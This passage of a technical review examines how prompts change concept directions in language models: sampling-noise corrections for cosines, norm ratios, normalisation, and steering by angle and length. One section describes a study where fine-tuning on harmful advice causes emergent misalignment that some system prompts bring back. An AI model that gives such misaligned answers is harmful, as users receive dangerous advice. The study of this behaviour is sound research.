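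Braun also found that formats with an instruction and no prefilled answer gave stable vectors from as few as 10 questions, with cosines above 0.95 for most datasets. These stable vectors aren't necessarily better estimates of the behavior. If every question in a dataset gets the same pair of instructions, as the thesis suggests, every activation difference includes the effect of replacing one fixed text with another. Drawing new questions doesn't measure how much the vector depends on the wording of those instructions.

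### Split halves of story-based vectors

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, provide enough data to see sampling noise shrink as the number of stories grows. They had two language models write 1,000 stories for each side of 1,036 concept pairs, such as honesty and deception, and computed a concept direction for each pair. The main tests used Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

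Scherbakov and colleagues presented the stories in five formats, including plain text, a user's message and a model's reply. The average cosines between formats ranged from 0.897 to 0.983, much higher than in Braun and colleagues' experiment. A likely reason is that they averaged the activations over the words of the story, which are the same in every format, while Braun and colleagues took activations from a single token whose role changed.

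With far fewer stories, the same format effect would look much larger. This table shows what a researcher should expect if the true cosine between two formats is 0.90 and each vector comes from different stories:

| Stories per side | Cosine within one format | Expected cosine between formats | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.39 to 0.47 | 0.35 to 0.42 | 65° to 69° |
| 128 | 0.91 to 0.93 | 0.82 to 0.84 | 33° to 35° |
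| 500, matched | 0.994 to 0.995 | about 0.90 | 26° |

Scherbakov and colleagues measured the within-format cosines. The expected cosines between formats are 0.90 times those values, so dividing an observed between-format cosine by the within-format cosine recovers 0.90 in every row. Charles Spearman introduced this kind of correction for correlations in 1904.

The measurements also agree with the noise formula. Using 16 times as many stories should divide the error variance by 16, which would raise cosines of 0.39 and 0.47 to 0.91 and 0.93. With 500 stories per side, the same calculation gives only about 0.98. The measured values are higher because each half kept the two stories written from the same setup together, which cancelled differences between setups and reduced the error variance to roughly a quarter.

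Changing the model that wrote the stories had a larger effect than changing the prompt format. Vectors from the two models' stories, each computed from up to 500 stories per side, had median cosines of 0.865 to 0.873. Dividing by 0.994 or 0.995 to correct for sampling noise raises these only to about 0.87 or 0.88, so noise explains almost none of the 29° difference. Each model's vectors still classified the other model's stories almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.993. Two concept directions can therefore separate the same examples despite a large angle between them.

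Scherbakov and colleagues also claim that two different changes of format shift a concept direction the same way, citing cosines of 0.47 to 0.59 between the two displacements. This is weak evidence if both displacements start from the same format, because the shared starting point alone can produce a cosine of about 0.5, as with Hu and colleagues' neutral template.

### A corrected comparison between conditions

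Dividing by the within-condition cosine is valid only if the errors of the two vectors are independent. A researcher who uses the same questions under prompts A and B can ensure this by splitting the questions into two halves and computing a direction from each half under each prompt. This gives four directions, A₁, A₂, B₁ and B₂. The cosines between A₁ and B₂ and between A₂ and B₁ compare the prompts without sharing any questions. The corrected cosine is

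½ [cos(A₁, B₂) + cos(A₂, B₁)] / √[cos(A₁, A₂) · cos(B₁, B₂)].

Suppose the vectors from two halves of the samples have a cosine of 0.80 under prompt A and 0.60 under prompt B, and the average cosine between prompts is 0.55. Dividing 0.55 by √(0.80 × 0.60), or 0.69, gives a corrected cosine of 0.79. This reduces the angle from 57° to 37°, so noise accounts for about 20° of the apparent rotation.

One random split can be unrepresentative, so the researcher should average each cosine over many splits before taking the ratio. To get a confidence interval, the researcher can repeat the whole calculation many times, each time on a new set of questions drawn with replacement, and take the middle 95 per cent of the results. All copies of a question must stay in the same half, or the halves will share errors again. The spread between splits is not a confidence interval, because every split uses the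 same questions.

If the interval includes 1, the researcher has not detected a change. Varshney notes that this does not prove the direction stayed the same, because that would require showing that any change is smaller than a limit chosen in advance. The correction is also unreliable when the within-condition cosines are close to zero. If both are 0.10, an error of 0.05 in the numerator changes the result by 0.5, and the corrected cosine can exceed 1. The researcher then needs more examples.

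Comparing the two halves measures only the variation from whatever differs between them. If the claim is about honesty prompts in general, each condition needs several wordings, and the halves should contain different wordings as well as different questions.

### Noise in the norm ratio

Sampling error also makes estimated directions too long. With n examples per class, the average squared length is δ² + 2dσ²/n, so noise adds length even when the classes do not differ. Varshney simulated this with 2,048 dimensions and 256 examples per class, which adds 16 to the squared length in units of σ². A true length of 3.0 came out as 5.00, and one of 0.5 as 4.03, so the ratio between them fell from 6 to 1.24.

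When conditions have different numbers of examples, noise can also make their estimated norms differ even if their true norms are equal. If both true norms are 3.0 but one condition has only 64 examples per class, its estimated norm is about √(9 + 64), or 8.5. The other condition's estimated norm is 5.0, so the ratio is 1.7 instead of 1.

Varshney corrects the length by subtracting the expected noise from the squared length. With the four half-sample directions, this correction doesn't require an estimate of σ. Because their errors are independent, A₁·A₂ equals the true squared length under prompt A on average, and the corrected norm ratio is √[(B₁·B₂) / (A₁·A₂)]. If either dot product is negative or close to zero, the data are too noisy to estimate the direction's length under that prompt. The corrected squared length was negative in 31 per cent of Varshney's simulations with a true length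 of 0.5.

The true length of a concept direction can also change because the differences from individual examples point in less similar directions. If two questions give the differences (4, 3) and (4, −3), each has length 5, but their average is (4, 0), which has length 4. Under another prompt, both differences might be (5, 0), so their average has length 5. The norm ratio is then 1.25, although every individual difference has length 5 under both prompts. Braun's thesis therefore compares the average length of the individual differences with the length of their average. Reporting both for each condition shows whether a concept direction is longer because the individual differences are longer or because they are more consistent.

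## What a change of norm does inside the model

A normalisation step rescales the vector before each attention and feed-forward block, so the blocks do not receive its original length. A change of norm acts less directly, by changing the size of what later blocks add relative to what the residual stream already contains. If a prompt makes a concept state 25 per cent longer, that does not by itself mean that the model represents the concept 25 per cent more strongly.

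### What the next block receives

Most language models use one of two kinds of normalisation. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight gᵢ:

RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = gᵢhᵢ / √(‖h‖²/d + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. LayerNorm subtracts the average entry first, so it divides by the standard deviation of the entries, and it usually adds a learned constant at the end. If we multiply h by a positive number α, the numerator and the denominator both grow by that factor, and it cancels. Apart from the effect of ε, αh and h look the same after either normalisation.

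Write N for the normalisation and f for the next block. In the models that *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) analyses, each block updates the stream by

h_next = h + f(N(h)).

Let u be the block's addition, f(N(h)). If we multiply the stream by α, the block receives the same input and adds the same u, so the result is

αh + u = α(h + u/α).

Lengthening the stream by a factor of α has the same effect as dividing the block's addition by α, because the next normalisation removes the overall factor of α.

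Suppose h = (20, 0) and the block adds (0, 5), which turns the stream by 14.0°. If h is 25 per cent longer, at (25, 0), the same addition turns it by 11.3°, and if h is 25 per cent shorter, at (15, 0), by 18.4°. The following blocks therefore receive a vector whose direction differs by 2.7° or 4.4° from the original case. After the last block, a final normalisation removes the length, so scaling the final vector leaves the predictions unchanged.

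If a vector's norm is 1.25 times as large under a second prompt and its angle is unchanged, the next block's addition is therefore 20 per cent smaller relative to the stream. This matters more when the additions are large. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* found that in Llama 3.1 70B the blocks' additions shrink sharply relative to the stream near the middle of the model and stay small until the last few layers. The same norm ratio should therefore have more effect early in that model than in most of its second half.

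The next block can even receive less of the concept from a longer state. Suppose that the first coordinate represents the concept and that two prompts produce the vectors (20, 0) and (20, 15), whose norm ratio is 1.25. Rescaled to length 1, they become (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The concept's coordinate was 20 in both, but the block receives 20 per cent less of it from the second prompt because that prompt also added 15 to the other coordinate.

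### Turning and scaling by the same distance

Vardhan and Teja tested how much the two kinds of change matter by applying them to a running model. To compare them fairly, they gave both the same Euclidean displacement δ. Scaling a vector by α moves it by |1 − α|‖h‖, and turning it by θ moves it by ‖h‖√(2(1 − cos θ)). Setting both equal to δ gives

α = 1 ± δ/‖h‖  and  θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²)).

With a length of 20 and a displacement of 5, these formulas give the familiar 25 per cent scaling and 14.4° turn.

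They turned or scaled the vectors at every token position in each of layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers. Each turn was toward a random perpendicular direction, and each scaling was randomly up or down. They then measured the model's average prediction loss on 281 Wikipedia sentences, which was 4.107 without any change. They also tested, on 200 pairs of sentences like "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs", whether the model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. It did so for 89.5 per cent of the pairs before any change.

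| Displacement | Loss increase, scaling | Loss increase, turning | Ratio | Accuracy drop, scaling | Accuracy drop, turning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 | – | – |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 | 20.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 2.2 | 33.5 points | 12.4 points |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 1.7 | 36.0 points | 22.1 points |

Rotating the activation vectors increased the loss far more than rescaling them did, although rescaling disrupted subject-verb agreement far more. Vardhan and Teja conclude that direction and length have partly separate functions.

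The loss results fit the mechanism above. Every block receives the turned vector at once, while scaling changes direction only indirectly and by a few degrees. Eight independent steps of 5 should add up to a distance of about 14 from the undisturbed vector. By layer 15, scaling had produced a distance of 12.7 and turning 35.9, so the blocks amplified the turns. By the final layer, the distances were 38.9 for scaling and 123.8 for turning. Vardhan and Teja acknowledge that the two changes match in size only where they apply them.

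The ratios at large displacements mean little. Turning by a displacement of 10 raised Pythia's loss to 11.2, which is higher than the loss of about 10.8 from guessing uniformly among its roughly 50,000 tokens. This contradicts Vardhan and Teja's explanation of the levelling off, which is that a model can't do worse than random predictions.

The agreement result is harder to interpret. Turning by a displacement of 5 raised perplexity from 61 to about 2,600, yet the model still chose the right sentence in 87.9 per cent of pairs. It can do this because the two sentences differ in one word, so any damage common to both cancels in the comparison. An accuracy drop and a loss increase therefore measure different things. The random sign of the scaling could also matter, because if one sentence of a pair is stretched while the other shrinks, their probabilities may move apart for reasons unrelated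 to grammar. Giving both sentences the same scaling would rule this out.

To explain the agreement result, Vardhan and Teja point out that words deeper in a sentence's grammatical tree tend to have longer vectors. The correlation is 0.142, so depth accounts for only 2 per cent of the variation in length. Scaling reduced the correlation to 0.036, but randomly changing the lengths would weaken any correlation with length, whether or not the model used that correlation.

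### Repairing attention and LayerNorm

Vardhan and Teja then tried to trace how the damage spreads. They stored the attention outputs from an undisturbed run, inserted them into a run with a displacement of 5, and measured how much of the loss increase disappeared. They did the same with the outputs of LayerNorm in layers 8 to 15.

| Restored component | Recovered loss, turning | Recovered loss, scaling |
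|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | 28.4% | 15.2% |
| LayerNorm outputs | 13.7% | 29.9% |

Attention receives its input from LayerNorm, so the two are not separate routes. This complicates the inference that turning the vector mainly disrupts attention, while scaling it acts more through LayerNorm. Restoring the LayerNorm outputs also restores the attention and feed-forward outputs in those layers. It should therefore recover at least as much of the damage as restoring the attention outputs alone, but for turning it recovered half as much.

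The feed-forward blocks may have been partly correcting the turn, in which case restoring their original outputs would do harm. The two experiments may also differ in some other way, since the undisturbed loss works out to 4.11 in one and 4.21 in the other.

When the LayerNorm repair gives the blocks in layers 8 to 15 clean inputs, they all make their normal additions, but about 70 per cent of the scaling damage remains. That part must come from the scaled stream itself as it continues into the later layers, where the normal additions have the wrong weight relative to everything else.

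### Other models and the limits of the experiment

In Pythia-1.4B, turning the activation vector by a displacement of 2 raised the loss 56.8 times as much as scaling it did, compared with 23.2 times in the smaller model. The ratio was 32.7 in OPT-1.3B, which also uses LayerNorm, but in that model restoring attention undid more of the damage from scaling than from turning. In TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, scaling instead raised the loss about five times as much as turning did.

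Vardhan and Teja suggest that the type of normalization is responsible. This is doubtful because RMSNorm and LayerNorm both remove the length. Results from other RMSNorm models also count against the suggestion. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) tested 18 models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Mixtral, Qwen and GPT-OSS families and concluded that direction, not length, drives their behavior.

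Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, changed a single vector near the end of Llama 3.1 8B, at the last token before the answer. They kept its norm constant and rotated it towards a direction built from the model's own step-by-step reasoning on the same question. They had used the correct answers to sort the reasoning states into those that helped and those that didn't. Rotating the vector towards the helpful states, and partly away from the others, raised average accuracy on 25 tasks from 46 to 85 per cent. Rotating it towards the unhelpful states lowered accuracy to 9 per cent. Direction therefore matters a great deal in this RMSNorm model, but these results don't show whether it matters more than norm, because the norm stayed constant.

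A simpler explanation for TinyLlama's result is that the same displacement is a larger fraction of a shorter vector. A displacement of 2 is a tenth of a vector of length 20 but the whole of a vector of length 2. Shortening the second vector by 2 would erase it, while rotating it by only 60° would displace it by the same amount and keep its length. If TinyLlama's vectors are much shorter than Pythia's in the middle layers, scaling could do more damage for this reason alone. Repeating the test with displacements set as a percentage of each vector's length would show whether this is the cause.

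The experiment also differs from an ordinary change of prompt because it disturbs every token in eight successive layers. It turns activations in random directions, whereas a prompt moves them in directions the model has learned to use. The five random seeds change the disturbances but not the sentences, and the grammatical test covers only subject-verb agreement.

### Steering with angle and length kept apart

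Steering separates the effects of angle and norm more cleanly because the researcher can set each independently. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) did this in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, using seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity.

They first asked whether length carries any information about these concepts. For each model and dataset, they trained one linear classifier on the full activation vectors, one on the vectors scaled to length 1, and one on the lengths alone. These are four of the 28 results:

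| Model and concept | Full vector | Unit vector | Length alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, sentiment (SST-2) | 92.5% | 92.4% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, truthfulness | 70.1% | 70.1% | 57.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, sentiment (IMDB) | 75.4% | 74.5% | 51.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, toxicity | 83.9% | 84.5% | 47.1% |

Removing the vectors' length never changed the classifiers' accuracy by more than 0.9 percentage points. Classifiers that used length alone were 45 to 58 per cent accurate, which is close to chance. A longer vector is therefore not a sign of more positive sentiment or more truth. These classifiers compare different texts, so we can't use them to determine whether a prompt changes the vector's length for the same text.

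For the steering test, let s be a concept direction of length 1, r the original length of the state, and v the direction of the part of the state perpendicular to s. Aparin and Gaintseva replaced each state at three quarters of the model's depth with

y = βr(γs + √(1 − γ²)v).

The number γ is the new cosine with the concept direction, and β is the norm ratio. They measured the change in a score for the target concept, such as the share of positive continuations, and the factor by which perplexity on ordinary text rose:

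| Cosine γ | Perplexity factor, β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.2 | Target score change, β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +2.03 | +1.59 | +0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.53 | +6.03 | +6.02 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.65 | +6.72 | +7.33 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +2.34 | +3.45 | +4.83 |

The angle accounted for most of the change in both measures. Making the state 20 per cent longer improved fluency when the turn was large, and Aparin and Gaintseva recommend treating length as a separate setting that controls stability. At γ = 0.7, however, perplexity was at least 83.5 times the original with either length, so the model could hardly produce usable text. At γ = 0.3, where steering already achieves most of its effect, length made almost no difference.

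A longer vector doesn't give the next block more information, because the block receives the same normalised vector for every value of β. This contradicts the suggestion that extra length adds capacity for the steered concept and the rest of the context. Extra length does reduce the relative weight of later additions. Suppose a state is perpendicular to s, and steering turns it until its cosine with s is γ = 0.7, keeping its length constant. The rest of its content shrinks to √(1 − 0.49), or 0.71, of its previous size, so later additions count 1.4 times as much relative to that content as before. If steering also multiplies the length by β = 1.2, they count only 1.17 times as much.

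Adding a multiple of s until the cosine reaches 0.7 leaves the rest of the content at its original size and makes the vector 1.4 times as long. In the experiment, this method was much more stable at large angles than rotating the vector at constant length, as this account predicts. It's also possible that the later blocks respond badly to a state that has turned so far, and that their additions are smaller relative to a longer vector. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

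### Comparing the two studies

Both studies find that direction contains nearly all the information a linear classifier can use. In Pythia-410M, Vardhan and Teja identified a word's part of speech with 82.3 per cent accuracy from the full vector and 81.6 per cent from its direction alone. The vector's norm alone gave 29.7 per cent, compared with 16.7 per cent by chance, so it did contain a little information in this case.

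In all the studies, a small change of norm did little harm to prediction. Changing the norm by a displacement of 2, about 10 per cent, in eight layers of Pythia-410M raised perplexity by 4 per cent. In the larger models with hardly any steering (γ = 0.1), increasing β from 0.9 to 1.2 raised perplexity by 2 per cent.

The results appear to conflict over whether length matters for anything specific. In Vardhan and Teja's experiment, scaling lowered Pythia's accuracy on subject-verb agreement by 20 points, while Aparin and Gaintseva's target scores moved by at most 2.5 points across values of β. But Aparin and Gaintseva scaled once, in one layer, by at most 20 per cent, and didn't test grammar. Vardhan and Teja scaled by about 25 per cent in eight layers. They also averaged over increases and decreases, so their results can't show whether lengthening does less harm than shortening. Both sets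 of results may be correct for their settings. Scaling the stream once in a Llama model and testing subject-verb agreement would show whether the loss of accuracy depends on repetition.

Aparin and Gaintseva also tested whether the direction of a turn matters, which affects how to interpret the random turns in Pythia. They kept a steered state's length and its cosine with the concept direction constant, and turned only its perpendicular part, by 0.2 radians (11.5°). Perplexity rose by 15 to 21 per cent for turns in a random direction, and by 32 to 43 per cent for turns along a principal component of the activations. Each range comes from only two settings, but the difference suggests that random turns understate the effect of turns in directions where activations naturally vary. Predicting the effect on the model from the angle between two prompts therefore also requires knowing which way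 the vector turned.

### Norms at different depths

Vectors usually get longer as they pass through the layers. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a derivation. If L blocks each add an independent random vector of length 1, the cross terms average to zero, so the expected squared length of the sum is L and its typical length is √L. The sum is then about twice as long after 16 blocks as after 4. To have as much influence as the existing sum, the next block must add a vector of length about √L, which in practice leads later blocks to produce larger outputs.

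The norm grows faster when the block outputs point in similar directions. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that early in training, when these outputs point roughly the same way as the original embedding, the norm can grow almost in proportion to the number of layers. Growth also depends partly on the architecture. In the paper's experiments, standard models reached norms up to 120 times as large as those of a redesigned model. *LayerRoPE* (2026) lists several other designs that limit this growth, some by rescaling what enters or leaves each block and others by replacing the single stream with several.

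The norm of a concept direction can grow even more across layers. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) computed a direction for a compliant persona by subtracting the mean activation under instructions to evade questions from the mean under instructions to answer them fully. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the direction's norm rose from 0.1 at layer 0 to 4.9 at layer 20 and 61 at layer 32. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 0.2 at layer 0 to 37 at layer 20 and 135 at layer 27.

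Zhong and Li attribute this growth to the accumulation of information in the residual stream. That may be part of the explanation, but the lengths alone don't show that the persona is twelve times as strong at Llama's layer 32 as at layer 20. If every activation's length doubled between two layers, the persona direction's length would double too, and the blocks would receive the same difference as before. The contrast between 37 and 4.9 at layer 20 also doesn't show that Qwen represents compliance more strongly than Llama. A norm ratio between prompts should therefore use vectors from the same layer of the same model. Comparing layers or models requires dividing each direction's length by the typical activation length at that layer of that model.

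Even within a layer, norms vary from text to text. Aparin and Gaintseva measured the standard deviation of the norm at the last prompt token as a percentage of the mean, again at three quarters of the depth. The average over ten collections of text was 8.0 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 7.2 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 52.7 per cent in Gemma-2-9B-it. If the norms for two unrelated prompts each vary by 8 per cent, their ratio typically differs from 1 by about 11 per cent. Ratios of 1.1 in Llama and 1.5 in Gemma are therefore not unusual.

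Token position affects the norm as much as the text does. Across all prompt tokens, the variation in norm was 140 per cent in the Llama model and 479 per cent in the Qwen model, mainly because of the first token, where massive activations often occur. A norm ratio needs to be compared with the spread of ratios for unrelated words at the same position in the same templates, just as a cosine needs a baseline.

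### Longer states and longer directions

The norm ratio of a concept state and the norm ratio of a concept direction answer different questions. A state's length includes everything the model holds at that position, most of which may be unrelated to the concept. A direction's length is the distance between the two class averages. Suppose true and false statements have these average states under a reference prompt and three other prompts:

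| Prompt | True average | False average | State norm ratio | Direction norm ratio | Angle between the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | (20, 1) | (20, −1) | 1.00 | 1.0 | 5.7° |
| Wider separation | (20, 3) | (20, −3) | 1.01 | 3.0 | 17.1° |
| Everything longer | (30, 1.5) | (30, −1.5) | 1.50 | 1.5 | 5.7° |
| Longer shared part | (40, 1) | (40, −1) | 2.00 | 1.0 | 2.9° |

The second prompt triples the distance between true and false statements but lengthens the states by only 1 per cent. The third lengthens both the states and the direction by 50 per cent, but after normalisation the next block receives the same vectors as under the reference prompt. The fourth doubles the length of the states but leaves the distance between the two classes unchanged, so the difference between them after normalisation is half as large. A researcher who reported only state norms would conclude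 that the fourth prompt strengthens the representation most, even though it weakens the truth signal that the next block receives.

We can solve this problem by correcting the direction's length for sampling noise and then dividing it by the typical length of the states. The result is 0.1 for the reference prompt, 0.3 for the second, 0.1 for the third and 0.05 for the fourth.

Moving the class averages further apart also doesn't necessarily make the classes easier to distinguish, because the individual statements may spread out too. If the averages for true and false statements are 2 units apart, and each class has a standard deviation of 0.5 along the line between them, the averages are four standard deviations apart. If another prompt moves the averages 6 units apart but raises the standard deviation to 3, they are only two standard deviations apart. The concept vector is three times as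 long, but true and false statements overlap more.

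## Whole hidden states under different instructions

Changing only the instruction changes the model's whole hidden state at the end of the prompt. Two studies from 2026 compare such states. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, by Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, uses the cosine between two states to predict how a model will behave. Cheng and Kriegeskorte fit a single map to all items instead of measuring an angle for each one.

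### Predicting behavior from a cosine

Models trained further on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, sometimes begin to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In one countermeasure, inoculation prompting, every training example begins with an instruction, called a system prompt, that openly asks for the bad behavior. Without that system prompt, the trained model mostly behaves well, but certain other system prompts bring the bad behavior back. Kwon and colleagues wanted to know which ones.

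They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on five sets of bad advice (medicine, finance, extreme sports, law and security), one set per model, always with the same inoculation prompt. They asked each model eight open questions under 18 system prompts, including an empty prompt, requests for good or bad advice, professional roles and ordinary assistant instructions. Another language model judged 50 answers to each question. In the 7B models, the average rate of misaligned answers was 1.2 per cent with the empty prompt and 48.1 per cent with the inoculation prompt.

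In a second, harmless test, the models learned to answer maths problems in a foreign language and in capital letters, with an inoculation prompt about capitals. Kwon and colleagues then measured how often 20 system prompts made the models use capitals again when answering 400 general questions.

For the predictor, they read the state h(q, t) at the last prompt token, for question q and system prompt t, before the model writes anything. They compared it with two reference vectors. One is μ, the average state over all training examples with the inoculation prompt p. The other is the state for the same question under the inoculation prompt, h(q, p). A system prompt's two scores are the averages over questions of

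cos(h(q, t), μ)  and  cos(h(q, t), h(q, p)).

The questions used to compute these scores are different from those used to measure behavior, so the content of particular questions can't produce the correlation. For each training set, Kwon and colleagues computed a rank correlation across the system prompts, and then they averaged these correlations. As a baseline, they used a separate embedding model to measure the similarity between the text of each system prompt and that of the inoculation prompt.

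| Behavior | Model | Cosine to the training average | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misaligned answers | 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The same-question reference gave a similar pattern.

The negative values for text similarity are probably due largely to the choice of prompts. Some of the 20 prompts forbid capitals, so they share a topic with the inoculation prompt. Others tell the model to sound like a town crier, which may well produce capitals, but their wording is very different from the inoculation prompt's. An embedding model that mainly captures topic would give the prompts that forbid capitals higher similarity scores than the town crier prompts.

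The inoculation prompt is one of the tested prompts, so its same-question cosine is 1 by definition. If it ranks first on both similarity and misaligned answers, leaving it out would lower the hidden-state correlations only slightly, from 0.89 to 0.87 and from 0.77 to 0.73. The text correlations would fall more, to 0.61 and 0.42.

### Ranking and absolute values

Neither formula subtracts a mean, so a high baseline cosine could inflate every score. This doesn't change the order of the scores if the remainders after subtracting the mean have equal norms. For example, with a baseline of 0.95, remainders with cosines of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 give observed cosines of 0.96, 0.975 and 0.99. A rank correlation with behavior therefore stays the same, but the observed values themselves mean little.

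Sentence encoders, which produce a vector for a whole sentence, show the same contrast between the order of cosines and their values. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) compared cosines from six encoders with human similarity ratings of 1,379 sentence pairs. All six ordered the pairs about equally well, with rank correlations between 0.813 and 0.864. But the average human rating of pairs with a cosine near 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.763 for one encoder and 0.189 for another. A cosine threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5 per cent of the pairs with one encoder and 84.5 per cent with another.

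Tacheny adjusted each encoder's cosine values by fitting an increasing curve that maps them to human ratings. An increasing curve preserves the order of pairs, so it can't correct a wrong order. Any two encoders still disagreed about which of two pairs was more similar in 8.0 to 14.8 per cent of cases. A warning threshold set on one model with Kwon and colleagues' method would therefore need refitting for another model, and probably for another layer.

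The ranking itself can fail when prompts give remainders of different lengths, because a prompt that barely moves the state from the mean gets a high raw cosine with almost any other state. Suppose the shared mean is (10, 0, 0) and the reference state is (10, 1, 0). One system prompt gives (10, 4, 0), whose remainder points the same way as the reference's, and another gives (10, 0, 1), whose remainder is perpendicular to it. Their raw cosines with the reference are 0.961 and 0.990, so the prompt with the perpendicular remainder ranks first. After centring, the cosines are 1 and 0, which reverses the ranking.

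The order could also change if a large coordinate varies between prompts, or if training leaves the scale of the coordinates undetermined. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, prove that the cosines are not unique for some simple linear models. That result carries over poorly to the residual stream, because normalisation restricts which changes of coordinates are possible.

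The high correlations suggest that the order was preserved reasonably well in Kwon and colleagues' models. Subtracting the average state over all system prompts before taking the cosine would show whether it could be preserved better.

### The choice of layer

Kwon and colleagues used the layer where the cosine to the training average had the highest rank correlation with behavior. If they chose the layer using the same prompts that produced the reported result, the analysis would be circular. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* defines circular analysis, or "double dipping", as selecting features of the data by a criterion tied to the outcome. Kwon and colleagues write in a figure caption that the layer sweep used held-out prompts, but their appendix lists only one set of prompts for each behavior, and their method section describes no split.

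Choosing the best layer can inflate the correlation. If the 7B model's 28 layers gave independent results and there were no true correlation, the best rank correlation over 18 prompts would average nearly 0.5 for one training set and about 0.2 for the mean of five independent sets. The real effect should be smaller because neighbouring layers have similar states. Selection can't explain a correlation of 0.89, but it could account for part of the 14B model's advantage over text similarity, which doesn't involve choosing a layer.

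Eighteen prompts are also too few for a precise comparison. For a single training set, the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 0.46 to 0.91 for a rank correlation of 0.77, and roughly 0.04 to 0.80 for a correlation of 0.51. Averaging over five training sets helps less than five separate studies would, because the prompts and the starting model are the same each time.

The selected layers were 16 and 32 for misaligned answers, and 27 and 47 for capitals. Kwon and colleagues take this as a sign that misalignment is a more abstract trait, while capitalisation is a surface feature that forms near the output. The best layer can also depend on how researchers extract the state. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compared hidden-state similarity with models' word associations. With prompts about a word's meaning, similarity matched the associations best in early to middle layers, while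 with an averaging method the best match came in later layers.

### Why the cosine might predict behavior

Kwon and colleagues say that their results are correlational and don't show that the similarity of the states causes the behavior to return. At least two other explanations are possible.

The model prepares its answer at the last prompt token, so the state there may already contain the behavior it is used to predict. This is most likely for capitals. Layers 27 and 47 are at or next to the end of models with 28 and 48 layers, where the state is almost a prediction of the first word, which was in capitals in the training examples. A high cosine there may mean only that the model is about to start with a capital letter, and the probability of a capitalised first word might predict the rest of the answer as well as the cosine does.

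The instruction's meaning could also affect the state and the behavior separately. Even in a model without the harmful training, a request for bad advice should produce worse answers and move the state towards that of an inoculation prompt that asks for bad behavior. Computing the same cosines in the original Qwen models would test this. If those cosines predicted the trained models' behavior equally well, the result would provide little evidence of how the training changed the states.

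A causal test would change the state and leave the prompt as it is, which Cheng and Kriegeskorte do in their study.

### One map for all items

Cheng and Kriegeskorte asked whether a single rule maps every item's hidden state under prompt A to its state under prompt B. If the item is a story, the model might be asked for its topic under prompt A and its emotion under prompt B. They gave three language models (OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B) 1,920 stories, 1,440 short passages and about 1,250 texts containing numbers, and they gave three vision-language models three sets of images. They read the state at the last prompt token in every layer.

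If x is an item's state under prompt A, and m_A and m_B are the average states under the two prompts, the five classes of map are these:

| Class | Predicted state under prompt B | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | x + m_B − m_A | one displacement for all items |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | cQ(x − m_A) + m_B | a common rotation or reflection Q and a single stretch factor c |
| Rotation with scaling per axis | DQ(x − m_A) + m_B | a separate stretch factor for each coordinate, in the diagonal matrix D |
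| Affine | M(x − m_A) + m_B | any matrix M, so coordinates can mix |
| Nonlinear | g(x − m_A) + m_B | a small neural network g |

Each class contains the one before it as a special case. The approach builds on earlier work that compares representations only after removing certain differences, such as rotations. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) defines a family of distances this way. The orthogonal Procrustes method finds the best Q, and the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) contrasts it with linear regression, which does not restrict Q to rotations and reflections.

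Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted each map on four fifths of the items and tested it on the rest, in five rounds. If yᵢ is the state of item i under prompt B and f is the fitted map, the measure is

R² = 1 − Σ ‖yᵢ − f(xᵢ)‖² / Σ ‖yᵢ − xᵢ‖²,

with sums over the held-out items. It is the share of the squared displacement that the map predicts. Each class's own share is the amount by which it raises R² above the previous class.

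### The same angle from three kinds of change

A small example shows what such a fit reveals that angles can't. Four items have states of length 5 under prompt A, and prompt B changes them in one of three ways:

| Change | (5, 0, 0) becomes | (0, 5, 0) becomes | (−5, 0, 0) becomes | (0, −5, 0) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common shift | (5, 0, 5) | (0, 5, 5) | (−5, 0, 5) | (0, −5, 5) |
| Common rotation | (5, 5, 0) | (−5, 5, 0) | (−5, −5, 0) | (5, −5, 0) |
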